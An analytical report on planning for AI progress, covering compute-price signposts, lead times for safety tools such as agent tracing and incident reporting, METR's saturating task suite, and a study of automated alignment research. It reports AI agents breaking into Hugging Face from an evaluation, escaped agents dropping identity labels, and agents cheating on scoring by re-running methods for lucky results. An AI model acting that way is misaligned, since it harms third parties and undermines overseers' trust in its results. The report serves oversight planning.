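A staged plan needs signposts, which are observations chosen in advance that will change the plan if they occur. A signpost's threshold should usually specify how long a change must last, because some of the most obvious signals are very noisy. The hourly price of renting an Nvidia B200 chip fell 31% in three weeks in June 2026, from $6.11 to $4.22. Cancelling an expansion in response would have been a mistake, because by early August the price had recovered to around $5.50 to $5.80, according to UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). Prices fell again in the autumn. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, citing The Information, reports one supplier's executive as saying that multi-year rental prices for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30 to 40% within weeks. It is too early to tell whether this is another false alarm.

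Price trackers also disagree. The data in UDN's article shows B200 rental prices rising by less than a fifth between January and August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites another tracker that showed them rising 120% between January and the autumn. A company should pick one series and keep using it.

The thresholds below are reasonable starting points for a mid-sized software company, and each company should adjust them to its own costs.

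| Observation | Threshold | Visible after | Decision it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model's success on 50 of the company's own tasks | 20 points better than the current model | Days | Switch models, then test which gap-filling tools to remove |
| Success on the company's longest tasks | No gain from three frontier releases in a row | 6 to 9 months | Build full versions of gap-filling tools |
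| Spending on agents | 1.5 times the plan for two months | 2 months | Raise the budget or cap use |
| Working time lost to usage limits and outages | Over 5% in a month | 1 month | Move some work to a second vendor |
| Agent-written changes per day | 18, in the example above | Days | Start automating review |
| Cost per completed task | Falls by less than a quarter in a year | 1 year | Consider one- or two-year contracts |
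| Multi-year chip rental prices | 30% lower for at least three months | 3 to 4 months | Postpone or renegotiate long rentals |
| METR's 50% time horizon | Under half the projected value, in two releases | Over a year | Reduce the next large order of capacity |

Evidence comes fastest for the decisions that are easiest to reverse. A company can find out within days whether a new model is better, and switch back if it isn't. But a change in METR's trend could take 14 months or more to become clear, about as long as the wait for new computing capacity. By then, the computers a buyer had ordered would be arriving. The evidence would help with an order that large only if the contract let the buyer act on it, so the right to cancel or delay may be worth paying extra for.

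## Tools for safety and oversight that take long to build

A company that waits too long for better evidence suffers most of the consequences itself, but other people suffer them when the missing tool is a way to trace a rogue agent to its operator or a test that would have caught a model lying. Companies have little commercial reason to build such tools early, and some take longer to put in place than a data centre. Funders, researchers and governments therefore have to decide which ones to start building before the agents that make them necessary exist.

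Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that work on many slow-to-build safety and oversight tools should start soon. Forethought is a research organisation concerned with existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The paper calls for more people to work on AI applications that help society see problems coming, such as forecasting tools, or that help rivals reach agreements, such as automated treaty verification. It also calls for work on tools against particular dangers, such as automated research into AI safety.

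### Which tools are worth speeding up

Forethought accepts that the market will produce most valuable applications soon after they become feasible, so extra effort is unlikely to bring one forward by decades. It may speed up an obviously profitable application by only weeks or months. It could save many months or even years if the application has few paying customers, is hard to imagine in advance, or is waiting on something other than better AI.

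Gaining a few months can still matter if it changes which of two events happens first. Suppose AI companies automate safety research three months before they automate the rest of AI research, instead of three months after. The difference is six months, and at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that agents can complete roughly triples in that time.

To speed up an application, Forethought suggests collecting the data and writing the tests that developers need to train models for it, building scaffolds, persuading companies to give it computing power, or removing obstacles to its use. It recommends automating tasks that come up often, have clear inputs and outputs, and are nearly within reach of current models. It advises against doing work that a later model could do with little effort. A scaffold that the next model will make obsolete can still be worth building if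 it helps during a critical period or produces data that stays useful.

There are good objections to this. Work that helps agents do safety research may also help them do all other AI research, so it could speed up the danger as well as the defence. Forethought warns that better coordination tools could help a small group take and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could lead to extortion or lock in bad choices. The market can also fill a gap quickly. Automated safety research looked more neglected in March 2025 than it does now that researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme are building systems for it.

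None of this is a strong reason to avoid the whole category, but it means a funder should judge each tool separately and check every few months whether someone else is building it. Some help costs very little. For example, Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* announced design sketches that others can build from.

### Lead time as the test

Agents can speed up only some of the work in most projects. They are already taking over a lot of the coding, though this can still be expensive. OpenAI reports that the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. That is around $50,000 a month, which few non-profits could afford for each member of staff. But the cost of a given piece of code is falling, while other parts of these projects still take as long as before.

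| Tool | Work agents can speed up | Work that takes calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity and attribution | Protocol code, lookup services | Adoption by operators and by the sites agents use |
| Incident reporting | Forms, filters, analysis software | Agreement on what to record, trust that reports stay private |
| Evaluation suites | Task environments, scoring programs | Human attempts at the same tasks |
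| Automated alignment research | Scaffolds, training code, experiments | Valid tests of bad behaviour, outside checks on the agents |

Rights to data also belong in the last column, since a hospital or company won't release its records sooner just because code has become easier to write.

If the work that agents can't shorten will take longer than the time left until people need the tool, the project is already late, and each further month of delay is another month without the tool. If that work will take much less time than is left, the builder can wait and let better agents do more of the coding.

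The trend affects when a tool will be needed but hardly affects when it will be ready. Suppose that a reporting standard would take 18 months to agree, and that people will need it once agents can complete one-month tasks. On METR's tasks, agents would reach that point in spring 2027 if the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every 3.6 months, and in late 2027 if it doubles every seven. The standard would arrive in mid-2028, too late in both cases, so people who disagree about the trend can agree to start now. If the standard took only nine months, whether it arrived in time would depend on the trend.

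### Tracing agents and reporting incidents

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct what the agents had done, while OpenAI separately found odd activity in the evaluation that the agents came from. The companies worked out who was responsible only when the two investigations connected, because nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to step in.

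Agents, like human hackers, are hard to trace. The problem is more urgent with agents because they act at machine speed across many systems and can do harm that no operator intended. The evidence is also split between the victim, who sees what the agent does, and the operator, who holds the records that show whose agent it is.

Agents could probably write much of the code for a tracing protocol, but the protocol is useful only if both agent operators and sites adopt it. If half of all operators attach an identity to their agents, and half of all sites can read it, sites can trace only about a quarter of the agents that visit them. Even with 80% adoption in each group, they can trace only 64%. That is a good reason to start early with the few companies that run the most agents.

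An attacker who wants to stay hidden will remove any label, and an agent that has escaped its sandbox may no longer carry one. *Who Owns This Agent?* therefore calls for a protocol that also covers adversaries who resist attribution, which is much harder to build. A simpler version would still help with careless operators, who usually have no reason to hide; OpenAI, for example, would presumably have wanted Hugging Face to call.

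A victim also needs somewhere to report what happened. Many companies already monitor their own AI systems, but they may not see an agent's effects on other people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes incident reporting with three parts: tools that let agents and other parties collect information and file reports, filters that stop spurious reports from flooding the system, and methods for analysing and answering reports at scale. Unusually, the agents themselves would file reports. They could provide far more information than people would, which makes the filters especially important.

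*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) draws on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what a report about an agent's security should contain. It suggests including the agent's memory and when the agent accessed it, the tools the agent used, and how much autonomy it had and could have had. The experts pointed out that reports could leak private data and that attackers could target the reporting system. Researchers don't yet know how to record incidents efficiently or tell whether a weakness in one agent exists in others.

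These open questions are a reason not to settle on a long, detailed standard this year, but a weaker reason to wait altogether, because researchers can't later study logs that operators didn't keep. A few operators could agree on a short reporting form and a contact address, use them for six months, then revise the form. Most of the slow work, such as deciding who may see the reports, would carry over to the next version.

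### How METR's task suite fell behind

METR's task suite shows that a tool can take longer to build than the trend in AI agents allows. In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks in the suite that take humans eight hours or more to 31, but only five of these had measured human times, down from six before the expansion.

A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the new suite "nearly saturated". On 8 May, METR added its notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues published the longer tasks on 20 November, more than six months after that notice. At the recent pace, the horizon would have grown by a factor of about three and a half in that time.

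METR had anticipated the problem and was working on longer tasks in January. The table shows how long a planner would have expected a task suite with a 16-hour ceiling to last at each of METR's three doubling times.

| Starting model | 196 days | 131 days | 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (1 hour) | April 2027 | August 2026 | February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 (5.3 hours) | October 2026 | June 2026 | April 2026 |

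Models reached the ceiling in spring 2026. METR's last two suites were about ten months apart, so work on a replacement would have had to start by summer 2025 for it to be ready in time. A planner who trusted the long-run rate in early 2025 could have put off starting until mid-2026. By January 2026 the choice of rate mattered much less, because even at the slowest rate models would reach the ceiling in less than ten months.

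METR has not published what it would have cost to time people on more tasks, so these figures are rough estimates. Having four people attempt each of the 26 long tasks without measured times would take about 1,560 hours if the tasks average 15 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate experienced researchers earned in a recent Anthropic study, that is about $234,000. Four attempts at each of fifty 40-hour tasks would cost $1.2 million at the same rate. Twenty people working full time could finish those attempts in ten weeks, though recruiting them and writing the tasks would take longer.

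If progress had then slowed, METR would have paid for these tasks a year or more before it needed them. Some tasks might have leaked in the meantime, and if agents never reached 40 hours, METR would have wasted most of the money. That is a serious risk for a non-profit, but it is small compared with what is at stake in the decisions people base on the chart. It may also become hard to measure later how long people take without AI, since some developers in METR's other studies already refuse to work without it.

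Better measurements of how long tasks take humans would improve estimates of AI time horizons more than estimates of how fast those horizons double. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a shared error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

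A planner who only wants to know how fast agents are improving could reasonably accept estimated task times, but one who needs to know what agents can do now should care much more about measured times. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that might change the doubling time.

METR could also use measures where agents take longer to reach the top score. Its expenditure horizon, as The Decoder notes, gives a graded result instead of a pass or a fail, so a stronger agent can keep scoring higher on the same problem. Tasks that need judgement don't have an obvious ceiling either, but people have to score the results each time a new model comes out.

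### What automated alignment researchers need

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether agents can do some of this research (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten known problems, including deception, caving to a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing ways to retrain a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip.

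The agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the study measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks, so they couldn't succeed by ignoring one. If they closed 75% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 50%, but the geometric mean would be zero.

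On all ten problems, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the people.

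The comparison is biased toward the agents. They could test about 150 methods and keep the best, while the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, which is a stronger sign that the agents didn't need much guidance.

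The agents cost about $4 an hour each in model use, so running five of them for 48 hours costs under $1,000, excluding the chips. A set of tests made this cheap labour useful. When the agents trained against a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. Many of the tests existed long before the agents did. One set of jailbreak tests dates from 2024, and one test of gender bias dates from 2018. People also inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark.

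The agents also needed checks against cheating. A separate program scored each trained model and kept the test data hidden from the agents, and monitors read the code before training began. Chen and colleagues still confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent re-ran the same method to get a better score by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result, but the agents made little effort to avoid detection.

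The check for damage to the model's general abilities was fairly weak, because it could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. A larger set of test questions would catch smaller losses and take little extra work.

Sharing results and reading earlier research also seemed to help. On one problem, the agents closed 23% of the gap when they could see each other's results and 17% when they couldn't. They closed 29% with a literature review and 21% without one. Each condition had only one run, so these differences could be luck.

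The scaffold looks like the easiest part to replace. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already released another open-source agent for similar work that March. An outside group would probably add more by writing new tests, especially hidden ones, than by building a third scaffold.

Tests for problems that nobody has measured yet are needed most. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic said that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It then added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Agents could train against a test like that only after someone had thought to write it.

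Chen and colleagues also tried a harder case, in which Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the retrained model reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is promising for problems with good tests, but it is much weaker evidence about research where people can't easily tell whether an answer is right. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the gains last through long further training on other tasks.

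### How much weight to give short timelines

Some people argue that safety work should focus on scenarios where very capable AI arrives soon, even if those scenarios are unlikely. If it arrives in two years, few people will have time to help, and each useful tool matters a lot. If it takes ten, later researchers with better agents can do much of the same work.

Suppose a team can choose between two projects. A quick one takes six months and is worth 10 if very capable AI arrives within two years, but only 4 if it arrives later, because others would probably have done the work by then. A slow one takes three years and is worth nothing in the short scenario and 12 in the long one. If p is the chance of the short scenario, the two projects are equally good when

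10p + 4(1 − p) = 12(1 − p)

which gives a p of 44%. If the quick project were worth 4 in both scenarios, the team would need to be 67% sure of the short one before choosing it. The extra value of early work can therefore justify planning for a scenario that the team thinks will probably not happen.

One reply is that a team can't finish much in so little time. If the quick project has only a 50% chance of being ready in the short scenario, the probability of that scenario, p, has to be 62% for the quick project to match the slow one. Another reply is that long timelines reward slower investments, such as training researchers who go on to train others. If this makes the slow project worth 20 instead of 12, p again has to be 62%, even if the quick project is certain to finish. With both changes, p has to be 76%.

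These replies affect which project to choose at the probabilities people now give. Zvi puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. At 45%, the quick project is barely better in the first version of the example and clearly worse once finishing on time is in doubt. Teams should therefore spend more effort estimating whether they can finish than refining their forecast of when such AI will arrive.

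Zvi also argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and equally bad if it assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback. A small team may have to accept one of these weaknesses, but a whole field can avoid both because different groups can prepare for different dates. Forethought suggested in 2025 that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on speeding up helpful applications, and that more than half might eventually do so. The 30% is a judgement with no calculation behind it, but it leaves most of the field free for other work.

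Tests and human baselines are useful in both scenarios, because large amounts of labour can arrive late and at short notice. At OpenAI, documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and growth picked up after the Hugging Face incident. A company that moves people and agents onto safety work in a hurry can make much better use of them if the tests already exist.
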